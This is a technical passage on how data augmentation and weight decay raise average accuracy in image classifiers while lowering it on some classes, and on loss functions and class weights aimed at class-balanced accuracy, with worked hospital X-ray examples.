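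For each class, a statistical test checked the hypothesis that regularisation had raised accuracy. For cropping on ResNet-50, the test rejected this hypothesis for 4.5% of classes at the 95% confidence level and 2.6% at the 99% level. Chance alone should produce no more than about 1% at the 99% level, so at least some of the losses are real. For cropping on the other models, the test rejected it at the 95% level for only 1.0% of classes with the vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt. The figures for weight decay were much higher, at 17.1% for DenseNet-121, 30.3% for ResNet-50 and 78.8% for ConvNeXt. Since almost four fifths of classes failed to improve on ConvNeXt, the penalty most likely did little good overall. The cropping results are better evidence that regularisation can improve the average while making a minority of classes worse.

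The damage can carry over to a new task. Developers often take a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, freeze its parameters and train only a new last layer. Balestriero and colleagues did this with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. On one class, number 8889, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the original ImageNet training included random cropping. The new last layer receives only the features that the frozen network computes, so if the earlier training discarded a detail that distinguishes this species, retraining the last layer cannot recover it. The ImageNet score does not show this loss.

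### Choosing one strength for every class

When practitioners tune the strength of regularisation on held-back images, they usually go by average accuracy. Let $a_k(s)$ be the accuracy on class $k$ at strength $s$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. The choice then maximises

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(s)$$

Average accuracy weights all classes equally, so a point of accuracy counts the same on every class. Suppose there are ten classes, and stronger cropping raises accuracy by 3 points on nine of them but lowers it by 20 points on the tenth. The average rises by 0.7 points, so the practitioner picks the stronger cropping. With 1,000 classes, the loss is even harder to notice. The 22-point loss on barn spiders lowers the average by only 0.022 points, and a gain of 0.023 points on each of the other classes would outweigh it.

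Class-balanced accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some classes falls, because it weights every class equally but sets no minimum for any of them. On ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each class, it equals ordinary accuracy.

The conflict arises because different classes do best at different regularisation strengths. In the experiments by Balestriero and colleagues, ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 77.14% with the default cropping limit of 8%. A finer search would have raised this to 77.29% with a limit of 10%. Picking the best strength separately for each class would give an average of 79.37%. That last figure is somewhat optimistic because it takes the best of many measurements on only 50 images per class, and no single model achieved it. It still suggests that tuning the common setting more finely would gain much less than finding a way to suit each class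 separately.

Balestriero and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the label still describes an image after cropping. Let $T_\alpha(x)$ be a cropped copy of an image $x$ with label $y$, and let $f^*$ be the function that gives the correct answer for any image. If a crop has lost the object, $f^*(T_\alpha(x))$ is no longer $y$, but training still uses $y$ as the target. A model flexible enough to fit all the training crops perfectly will output $y$ for this one too, so it must differ from $f^*$. For example, it will learn to wrongly answer "barn spider" for a crop that contains only a web and a wall.

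How soon this happens depends on the class. When six networks already trained on ImageNet were tested on cropped images, their average accuracy over all classes began to fall when less than about 30% of the image remained. For some classes, 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The same cropping rule therefore leaves some classes with many informative training images and others with few. This imbalance arises during training even if the dataset has equal numbers of images per class, so it can't be detected from the class counts.

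This argument does not cover weight decay, which leaves the images unchanged. The example of the hospital's two signs suggests one possible reason why weight decay affects classes unevenly. Even when two classes have the same number of images, the features that identify one may appear in fewer images than the features that identify the other. Weight decay would then reduce accuracy more on classes that depend on rare features.

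### Ambiguous labels and real errors

Some of the reported accuracy losses come from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, although many photographs show several objects and some classes are almost synonyms. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the cropping experiment with ten ResNet-50 models at each strength. They scored the results against the official labels and again against labels from Beyer and colleagues, whose human annotators had reviewed possible labels for each validation image. In the second scoring, an answer counted as correct if it matched any label the annotators had accepted.

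The new labels removed much of the measured damage. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points compared with their best result at any strength fell from 83 with the official labels to 37 with the reassessed ones. No class lost more than 11 points with the reassessed labels, whereas earlier studies had reported losses of up to 20. The 50 classes that suffered most under the official labels lost an average of 5 points by those labels but only 1 point by the reassessed ones. In this replication, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% by the official labels, but by the reassessed labels the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy on that class. The harm in this example, the most quoted one, therefore came largely from which acceptable label the model chose.

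Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which classes the models confused more often under strong cropping. They left out the animal classes, where labelling errors are especially common, and sorted the confusions in the worst-affected remaining classes into four types. The table gives an example of each. "Shared labels" is how often the annotators accepted both labels for an image that had one of them.

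| Type of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Shared labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok | 9% |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Seashore and sandbar | 64% |
| Practically the same class | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow | 0% |

Nobody is likely to mind if a model labels an image "sunglasses" instead of "sunglass". When two objects often appear together, whether the confusion matters depends on the image. Graduates often wear a mortarboard with an academic gown, and strong cropping increased the share of gown images that the model labelled "mortarboard" by 18 percentage points. If both objects are visible, either label is acceptable. But cropping also produces training images that show only the cap and carry the label "academic gown", so the model may later label an image "academic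 gown" when it shows only a cap, which would still be a mistake with better labels.

They also do not justify mistaking a frying pan for a wok or a towel for a pillow, and these two types make up 63% of the confusions. The percentages are approximate because the researchers sorted the pairs with imperfect measures of word similarity and label overlap. Part of the remaining damage may come from the small imbalance in ImageNet, where 104 classes have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of these were among the worst affected.

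The study suggests that the problem is smaller than it seemed, but of much the same kind. The researchers warn against concluding that augmentation does no harm. Their method also slightly exaggerates the losses, because it compares the result under the strongest cropping with the best of ten results, and the best of several noisy results is partly luck.

### Results on other data and with other augmentations

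Kirichenko and colleagues found similar patterns with two other networks, EfficientNet and a vision transformer. They also tested RandAugment, which randomly changes an image's colour, position and shape. It raised the transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. On Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, random cropping raised average accuracy by 2 points but lowered it for some classes.

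Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment on three datasets of much smaller images, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. A ResNet-50's accuracy on sandals kept rising until cropping removed 36% of each picture, and peaked at 99.4%. Its accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when cropping removed only 10%, and was close to zero at 43%. A sandal is easy to recognise from a part, but a piece of a coat could just as well belong to a shirt.

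A second network, EfficientNetV2S, behaved much like ResNet-50 on the clothing pictures. With a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of small patches, the rapid decline began later, at 30% instead of 23% for coats and at 47% instead of 40% for dresses, but the best overall accuracy was marginally lower. These results come from four runs per setting, and the networks were compared on only one dataset.

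Many of the largest drops in this study occur at crop strengths that no one choosing by average accuracy would use. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy peaked at 76.4% with a 10% crop and fell to about 21% with a 70% crop. The drops show how differently cropping affects the classes, but a class's loss results from improving the average only if it occurs at or below the chosen strength.

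Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied methods that combine two training images. Mixup blends the images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image might count as 60% dolphin and 40% beetle. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into the other. PuzzleMix is designed to keep the most informative parts of both. These methods adjust the label along with the image, so one might expect them to avoid the problem of a cropped object with an unchanged label.

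Mixup and CutMix raised average accuracy but lowered it on some classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Mixup raised one network's average accuracy from 78.89% to 80.38%. Accuracy rose on 76 classes and fell on 24, with beetles gaining 7.3 points and dolphins losing 6.7. On ImageNet, Mixup raised the average from 76.89% to 77.75% but lowered accuracy on 332 of the 1,000 classes, while CutMix raised the average to 78.52% and lowered accuracy on 225. Lee and colleagues found that the model's confidence also fell more on the classes that lost accuracy, and that mixing seemed to destroy the information about these classes faster.

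The count of 332 harmed classes includes every class whose accuracy fell at all. The average loss among them was 2.19 points, or about one validation image out of 50. Averaging five training runs reduced chance variation, but some classes still varied considerably from run to run. The larger losses, such as the one on dolphins, are therefore more informative than the count.

Augmentation does not always widen the gap between strong and weak classes. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (Jiang, Ban and Weng, 2024) compared the range of class accuracies with and without cropping. Under ordinary training, cropping widened the range by 0.5 to 1.0 points on four datasets, but the variation between settings was about as large as the effect. On ImageNet, it narrowed the range by 3 points. Some classes can still lose a lot of accuracy when the range narrows,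 because the classes that lose accuracy need not be the weakest ones. A single measure of spread can therefore hide these losses, as an average can.

These image experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and most used ResNet-50, a design from 2015. They are better evidence that the effect exists than of how strong it is in much larger models trained on far more data.

### Attempts to protect the weaker classes

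Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping harms, but accuracy on those classes fell just as fast as before. They suggested that augmentation regularises the whole network, so exempting a few per cent of the classes hardly changes its effect.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. For example, a close crop of a car often shows just a wheel but is still labelled "car", so a model trained on such crops can classify a picture of a wheel as a car. Exempting the wheel class from cropping leaves these misleading crops in the training data, so the cropping of cars has to change instead.

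Their method identifies classes whose labels the model applies to too many images as cropping gets stronger. For each of these classes, it chooses the cropping strength that minimises the sum of false positives and false negatives. All other classes keep the strongest cropping. The table compares the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the official labels.

| Cropping during training | Average accuracy | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
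|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all (8% limit) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for all (60% limit) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Exempting the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. Adjusting the over-predicted classes improved the affected group by 2.4 points and lowered average accuracy by only 0.11 points. Mild cropping for every class would improve this group by a little more than twice as much, but it would lower average accuracy by more than 2 points. With the vision transformer, changing just ten classes raised accuracy on the affected group from 52.28% to 55.49%.

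Kirichenko and colleagues selected the classes and strengths using the same validation images on which they measured the improvement, so the gain on new images may be smaller. The method also requires training several models at different strengths before the final one. They tried a quicker approach, training a finished model briefly with the adjusted cropping, but accuracy on the affected classes fell from 53.93% to 53.4%.

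Detecting the problem also takes a lot of compute, because one cannot tell from a single model which classes would have done better with a milder setting. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training at least one additional model with weaker augmentation and comparing the errors class by class. Angelakis and Rass ran a fuller search with 112 models, instead of the 1,860 the original design would have required, by testing fewer strengths with fewer repetitions.

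For mixed images, Lee and colleagues propose DropMix, which leaves a random share of the training data unmixed. On CIFAR-100, leaving 40% unmixed reduced the number of classes harmed by Mixup from 24 to 18 and raised average accuracy from 80.38% to 80.71%. On ImageNet, leaving 10% unmixed reduced the number of harmed classes from 332 to 316 with Mixup and from 225 to 187 with CutMix, and raised both averages by almost 0.2 points. Results with PuzzleMix were less consistent, and two networks lost a little average accuracy. DropMix requires no extra computation and no information about individual classes. But the researchers normally chose the unmixed share by average accuracy, so the weaker classes benefited only because the share that raised the average also happened to help them.

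Jiang and colleagues changed the objective itself. They describe training as a game between two players. One adjusts the model to maximise a weighted average of the class accuracies, and the other chooses the weights to make that average as low as possible, which means putting more weight on the classes with poor results. After each pass through the training data, the method updates the weight $w_i$ of class $i$ from its accuracy $v_i$:

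$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{-\tau v_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\tau v_j}}$$

The number $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose two classes start with equal weights and have accuracies of 90% and 50%. With $\tau = 1$, the weights become about 0.40 and 0.60 after one update. If the accuracies did not change, the weaker class would have about 55 times the weight of the stronger class after ten updates.

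If all the weight went to the weakest class, the other classes would not count in training, and one of them would then become the weakest and receive all the weight in turn. Jiang and colleagues observed this back-and-forth in their experiments, and training did not settle. Their method, CLAM, therefore gives every class a minimum weight. This minimum makes training stable, but the method no longer maximises the accuracy of the weakest class alone, and someone still has to choose a compromise between that class and the average.

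CLAM raised the mean accuracy of the weakest tenth of classes, averaged over eight cropping strengths, on all five datasets in the main comparison. It rose from 53.6% to 56.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.4% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10. The improvement on ImageNet, from 35.9% to 36.7%, was much less certain, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.9 points. The reported effect on overall accuracy was limited.

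One weakness of CLAM is that it sets the weights according to accuracy on the training images. A network that has memorised these images gets nearly all of them right in every class, so training accuracy gives little basis for weighting the classes differently, even if some do badly on new images. Using held-back images would be sounder in theory, but the researchers found that it lowered accuracy on the test images, possibly because it left less data for training.

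## Putting class-balanced accuracy into the loss

CLAM adjusts class weights during training. Researchers more often choose class-balanced accuracy as the goal in advance and look for a loss whose minimum gives the highest possible score. Whether that serves the user depends on how a model with the highest score would label its inputs.

### The labels that maximise class-balanced accuracy

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $y$, $p(y)$ the base rate of that class, and $h(x)$ the label that the model chooses. With $K$ classes, class-balanced accuracy is

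$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} P\bigl(h(x)=y \mid y\bigr) \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{p(h(x)\mid x)}{p(h(x))}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all inputs, and the second expression follows from Bayes' rule. Each input contributes one ratio, the probability of the chosen class divided by that class's base rate. The choice for one input doesn't affect the ratio for another, so a model gets the highest score by always choosing the class with the largest ratio. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*. Plain accuracy doesn't divide by the base rate, so the best choice there is the most probable class.

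At the hospital, where 1% of the X-rays show pneumonia, the rule labels an X-ray "pneumonia" when $p/0.01$ is greater than $(1-p)/0.99$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 1%. With two classes, the threshold always equals the base rate, while for plain accuracy it is always 50%. An X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia has a ratio of 20 for pneumonia and 0.81 for healthy, so this rule labels it "pneumonia", while the rule for plain accuracy labels it "healthy".

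With more classes, the chosen label can be very improbable. Suppose three diagnoses have base rates of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a patient's probabilities for them are 70%, 25% and 5%. Dividing each probability by its base rate gives ratios of about 0.8, 2.8 and 5. The rule selects the third diagnosis because it has the highest ratio, but that diagnosis is wrong for 95% of such patients.

The ratio is proportional to $p(x \mid y)$, which measures how common such an input is within the class. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that the best labels therefore don't depend on how common each class is, which they consider desirable. A doctor may disagree, because the rule labels a given shadow on an X-ray the same way during an epidemic as in a quiet month, even though the shadow is much more likely to be pneumonia during the epidemic.

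### A 90% score with mostly false alarms

A test that detects 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity) has a class-balanced accuracy of 90% at every base rate. The share of its alarms that are true changes with the base rate, as the figures for 10,000 patients show.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
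| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

At a base rate of 1%, the test narrows 10,000 patients down to 1,080, including 90 of the 100 who are sick. Like the exaggerating model, it can help decide whom to examine again but not whom to treat, although its score is the same for both uses.

A higher score also doesn't guarantee that the model does more good than harm. A model that never raises an alarm misses all 100 sick patients. The test prevents 90 of these misses but raises 990 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. For a user who considers a missed case five times as bad, the test, with 90% class-balanced accuracy, is worse than the model that never raises an alarm, which has 50%.

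### Substitute losses and consistency

Suppose the user wants the highest class-balanced accuracy. Like plain accuracy, this score gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so training needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

A substitute loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the intended error, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Cross-entropy is consistent for plain accuracy because it is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, and choosing the most probable class then maximizes accuracy. It is not consistent for class-balanced accuracy, which is maximized by choosing the class with the largest ratio of probability to overall frequency, and this is often not the most probable class.

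Menon and colleagues describe most of the proposed substitutes with one formula:

$$\ell = \alpha_y \log\Bigl[1+\sum_{y'\neq y} e^{\Delta_{yy'}}\,e^{f_{y'}(x)-f_y(x)}\Bigr]$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the model's score for the correct class $y$, and $f_{y'}(x)$ is its score for a rival class. The number $\alpha_y$ is an ordinary class weight, and $\Delta_{yy'}$ is a margin, the extra lead the correct class needs over the rival to achieve the same loss. Plain cross-entropy has weights of 1 and margins of 0.

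With two classes, one can calculate the probability at which the best possible model switches its label from healthy to pneumonia. At that point the two scores are equal and the slope of the expected loss is zero, so

$$p\,\alpha_1\,\sigma(\Delta_1) = (1-p)\,\alpha_0\,\sigma(\Delta_0), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where 1 marks the pneumonia images and 0 the healthy ones. A consistent loss must give 1% for the hospital.

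| Loss | Weights (pneumonia, healthy) | Margins (pneumonia, healthy) | Switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 100, 1.01 | 0, 0 | 1% |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 1, 1 | 4.6, −4.6 | 1% |
| Adaptive margin | 1, 1 | 3.16, 1.00 | 43% |
| Equalised margin | 1, 1 | −0.01, −4.6 | 2% |

### Class weights and resampling

Inverse-frequency weights divide the loss on each example by the base rate of its class. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this weighting is enough to maximize class-balanced accuracy. But the model's outputs are no longer the patients' real chances of pneumonia. In the logistic regression example, a 20% chance became an output of 96%.

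Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats rare examples, and undersampling discards common ones. SMOTE creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. Drawing each class equally often has the same average effect as inverse-frequency weights. But undersampling wastes data when one class is very rare. To balance the 10 pneumonia X-rays, the hospital would have to discard 980 of its 990 healthy ones.

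*An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024) examines a less obvious side effect of balancing, which is more disagreement between models that perform about equally well. On each of 20 datasets, the researchers trained several models, kept those whose performance was close to the best, and counted how often the others contradicted the best one on individual cases. Disagreement increased after oversampling, SMOTE and two kinds of undersampling, and partial balancing didn't reduce it. For a patient, this means the diagnosis depends more on which of several equally good models the hospital happens to install. Some of the added disagreement may be unavoidable, since models that call almost everyone healthy agree on almost everyone. The study also compared only a few models per dataset.

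### Logit adjustment

Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's base rate from that class's logit, which is the same as dividing the class's probability by its base rate. For the suspicious X-ray, the logarithms of the probabilities are −1.61 for pneumonia and −0.22 for healthy. Subtracting the logarithms of the base rates, log 0.01 and log 0.99, gives 3.00 and −0.21, so the label becomes "pneumonia". Menon and colleagues trace the technique back at least to 2000. They also multiply the correction by an adjustable number $\tau$, which is 1 in the basic version.

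The correction can happen after training, which leaves the original probabilities available for other uses, or within the training loss. The second method adds the logarithm of each class's base rate to its score during training and omits it at prediction. The model learns scores that compensate for this addition, so at prediction they favour rare classes by the right amount. Using both methods applies the correction twice and distorts the result.

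Menon and colleagues tested both versions on image collections with a few common classes and many rare ones. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, plain cross-entropy had a class-balanced error of 27.2%. Adjustment after training reduced this to 22.6%, and the adjusted loss reduced it to 22.3%. With the best value of $\tau$, adjustment after training had an error of 19.1%, although choosing the best of many values may overstate the improvement. On iNaturalist, the error fell from 38.7% to 34.0% with adjustment after training and to 33.6% with the adjusted loss.

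Their paper describes these techniques as consistently better than existing ones, which is slightly too strong. On ImageNet, an older method that rescales the last layer had an error rate of 49.4% after tuning, compared with 49.6% for tuned adjustment after training, though the adjusted loss beat both at 48.9%. On iNaturalist, a method that switches class weights on late in training had an error rate of 32.0%.

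Adjustment after training also needs accurate probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that the corrected model is unbiased only if the original model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Menon and colleagues recommend tuning $\tau$ or calibrating the network first. Adjustment also assumes that each class looks the same in the training data as in later use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that a few training images may not represent a rare class well enough for this to hold. Ten X-rays are unlikely to show every form that pneumonia can take, and a correction based on class counts can't supply the missing forms.

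### Margin-based losses

Adaptive margin losses require a bigger lead for the correct class when that class is rare. In the best-known version, LDAM, the margin is proportional to the base rate raised to the power −1/4. With the hospital's base rates, this only moves the switching point from 50% to 43%, and multiplying both margins by a constant never gets it below 42%. The shift is small because healthy images also get a positive margin, which largely cancels the effect. Logit adjustment avoids this by making the margin depend on both classes, so the loss requires a larger lead when the correct class is the rarer of the two and a smaller lead when it is the more common.

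Training on an image of a common class normally lowers the scores of all other classes, so almost every image lowers the scores of rare classes. The equalised margin loss weakens this effect. In the logarithmic form that Menon and colleagues tested, it brings the switching point to 2%, which is close to the correct 1%, but the loss is still inconsistent.

Inconsistency may matter little if the classes hardly overlap. When a model can separate them perfectly in the training data, the exact probability at which it switches its prediction from one class to the other hardly matters, and a wide margin around the rare class can help it classify new examples. The theoretical guarantee for LDAM covers this situation, but not X-rays on which sick and healthy patients look alike.

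### Smooth approximations of the score

A more literal approach is to keep the formula for class-balanced accuracy and make its steps smooth. Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *AnyLoss*, do this for any two-class measure that depends only on the numbers of correct and incorrect labels. They replace the sharp threshold at 50% with a steep curve:

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L(p-0.5)}}$$

Han and colleagues chose $L = 73$, which turns a probability of 60% into 0.999 and a probability of 20% into practically zero. Adding up these values gives approximate counts of true and false alarms, which go into the formula for the score. The loss is 1 minus that score. If $L$ is too small, the values are too far from real labels. If it is too large, the computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1 and learning stops, as happened in a test with $L = 100$. Han and colleagues report particularly good results on imbalanced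 data.

Even when $L$ is in the right range, the steep curve makes this loss nearly ignore confident mistakes, which cross-entropy pushes hardest to correct. For a pneumonia patient whose predicted probability is 20%, a change in the model's score changes $A$ by only a few billionths as much, whereas the slope of cross-entropy is 0.8. Class-balanced accuracy also needs examples of both classes to make sense, but a batch of 32 X-rays would contain no pneumonia almost three quarters of the time. The loss also doesn't train the model to output realistic probabilities, since only the side of the threshold matters.

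### Guarantees for models of limited flexibility

Consistency in the usual sense concerns models that can represent any function. Cortes and colleagues wanted guarantees for more limited models and for training that stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so they proposed two families of losses.

Generalised logit-adjusted losses (GLA) replace $-\log t$ in cross-entropy with $(1-t^q)/q$, where $t$ is the probability of the correct class and $q$ is between 0 and 1. This caps the loss from any single mistake. The shift for the base rate becomes $\log p(y)/(1-q)$, and $q = 0$ gives the ordinary logit-adjusted loss. Generalised class-aware losses (GCA) use inverse-frequency weights and divide the scores by a separate scale for each class. The default scale is the cube root of the number of training examples in the class.

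The guarantees limit how far class-balanced error can be from its best value when the training loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its own. If the models are flexible enough to contain the best solution, the limits on the sum of the per-class errors are

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{p_{\min}} \;\text{ for GLA with } q=0, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}} \;\text{ for GCA with } q=0$$

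where $p_{\min}$ is the base rate of the rarest class. At 1%, the factors are 100 and 10. (The comparison is not exact, because $\varepsilon$ refers to a different loss in each case.) The GLA guarantee also requires that the model can produce any combination of scores. Cortes and colleagues construct an example with linear models of fixed parameter size in which the best model under the logit-adjusted loss separates the classes along the wrong line. Weight decay is a softer restriction on parameter size, so it too can undermine the guarantee.

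They tested the losses with a small standard network, ResNet-32. The table shows class-balanced errors when the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest and class sizes fell gradually between them.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% | 53.5% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 28.0% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| LDAM | 26.6% | 60.4% | 52.0% |
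| Logit-adjusted | 22.3% | 56.2% | 51.4% |
| GCA | 21.9% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| GLA | 20.7% | 53.7% | 50.4% |

GCA was slightly ahead of GLA at an imbalance ratio of 1,000 to 1, but the researchers thinned out the test images in the same proportions as the training images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the rarest classes would have had no test images at that ratio. This probably explains why plain cross-entropy's error on CIFAR-100 fell to 38% even though the imbalance was more severe.

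The guarantee for GCA does not explain its good results. The proof sets all class scales to 1, which with $q = 0$ turns GCA into class-weighted cross-entropy. So the better of the two guarantees applies to that loss, yet it did worse than unweighted cross-entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons. The new losses were also not compared with adjustment after training. In earlier experiments by Menon and colleagues, with the same network and degree of imbalance, this adjustment gave an error of 19.1% on CIFAR-10, better than GLA, but 57.9% on CIFAR-100.

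### Why class weights fade in large networks

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) offers a likely explanation for the poor results of class weights. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared in networks without regularisation. The same happened when the researchers mislabelled 5% of the images, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too. The weights also did not make up for a shortage of cats or dogs in the training data.

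Once the network can fit every training image, the class weights have no trade-off to control, as with several tasks in a wide enough network. On new images, the network still makes mistakes and there is a trade-off between the two classes, which is what the user chose the weights to control.

A small example shows what happens to the boundary between the classes. Suppose a healthy image has a feature value of $x = 0$, a pneumonia image has $x = 1$, and mistakes on the pneumonia image count 99 times as much. The model's score for pneumonia is $b + wx$, and the label changes where this score is zero. Once both images are well on the correct side, the loss on each is roughly its weight times $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. For a given $w$, the best $b$ puts the boundary at about

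$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\log 99}{2w}$$

With $w = 10$, the boundary is at 0.27, so the model labels most of the space between the two images "pneumonia", as the user intended. But a larger $w$ always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing $w$. The boundary moves to 0.39 at $w = 20$ and 0.48 at $w = 100$, approaching the midpoint, where it would be without class weights. This happens because multiplying $e^{-m}$ by 99 is the same as subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which matters less as the scores grow.

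Soudry and colleagues had proved that, for linear models, the boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the analysis to non-linear networks under certain conditions.

The process is slow because the slope of the loss shrinks as the fit improves. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers normally train such a model for three or four. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

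### How weight decay and early stopping bring the weights back

Weight decay keeps $w$ from growing without limit. In the example with two images, where the class weight is 99, a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$ with $\lambda$ at about 0.0065 stops $w$ at 10 and puts the boundary at 0.27. Reducing $\lambda$ to about 0.00002 lets $w$ reach 20 and moves the boundary to 0.39. A developer who adjusts $\lambda$ only to improve performance on new data therefore also changes how the model treats the two classes, without changing the class weights that are meant to control this.

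In Byrd and Lipton's image experiments, weight decay restored part of the effect of the class weights. They call it the wrong abstraction because nobody knows how much weight decay is needed to produce the intended balance between classes. Dropout, which does not penalise large parameters, had no such effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the class weights' influence, for reasons that remain unclear.

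Weight decay may not be a reliable remedy. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that weight decay restored the effect of class weights when cats and dogs were equally common, but not when one class was scarce, which is when people usually want the weights.

Early stopping works in a similar way, by ending training while $w$ is still small. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses this phase, in which class weights can help even though they do not change the result of very long training. The trade-off between the classes then depends on the number of passes over the data as well as on the weights.

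Other remedies change the loss so that its effect does not depend on when training stops. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall like a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss is the weight divided by the margin, the boundary in the two-image example is at $1/(1+\sqrt{99})$, or 0.09, however large $w$ becomes. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves for linear models that multiplying the scores by class-specific numbers gives rare classes larger margins. Logit adjustment inside the loss only adds constants to the scores, so its effect should eventually fade too.

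Methods that work in large networks do not necessarily work in small ones. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (Holland and Hamada, 2024) tested a method that aims for balanced accuracy across images with different amounts of noise. The method had done well in networks that could fit every image, but its balanced accuracy dropped sharply in a much smaller network.

Undersampling did change the predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, and they suggest it as an alternative when there is enough data to discard some. Adjusting the scores after training does not depend on class weights, but a network that has fitted every training image often gives extreme scores to new ones. If it scores "healthy" 20 points above "pneumonia" for a patient who has pneumonia, the hospital's correction of 4.6 points will not change the label.

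## When weighting errors by their cost weakens learning

Class weights sometimes reflect how bad each kind of error is, rather than how rare a class is. For example, a user who considers a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm can put that ratio into the training loss. *Misaligned by Design*, a November 2025 working paper by Autor and colleagues, compared weighted training with a simpler procedure that trains on ordinary cross-entropy and then corrects the predicted probabilities to account for the weights. The simpler procedure did better on chest X-rays and small photographs, even when the researchers scored both by the weighted loss. This contradicts what they call the aligned learning premise, the assumption that training on the user's weighted loss produces the best model for that user. The US National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, does not peer-review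 its working papers.

### Learning the probabilities and choosing an answer

The paper divides a classifier's task into learning and choosing. For the hospital's suspicious X-rays, learning means finding out that 20% of them show pneumonia, and choosing means deciding what to output given that figure. The costs of errors obviously matter for choosing, but less obviously for learning.

Autor and colleagues distinguish these steps only to analyse a network's outputs; the network does not carry them out separately. One can find out what a model has learned by collecting the test images that received the same output and counting how many show pneumonia. If 20% do, the model has identified a group with a 20% risk, even if its output for them is 96%.

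Doctors also differ in both caution and skill. In the lecture slides *Roy Models*, Autor (2026) discusses a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 4.7 million chest X-ray cases and 3,199 radiologists at American veterans' hospitals. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution, so some must have been worse at reading the images. Telling a less skilled radiologist to be more cautious changes how readily they diagnose pneumonia, but not how well they read the images. Autor argues that class weights, which are meant to make a model more cautious, can also make it worse at reading the images.

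### The best output under a weighted loss

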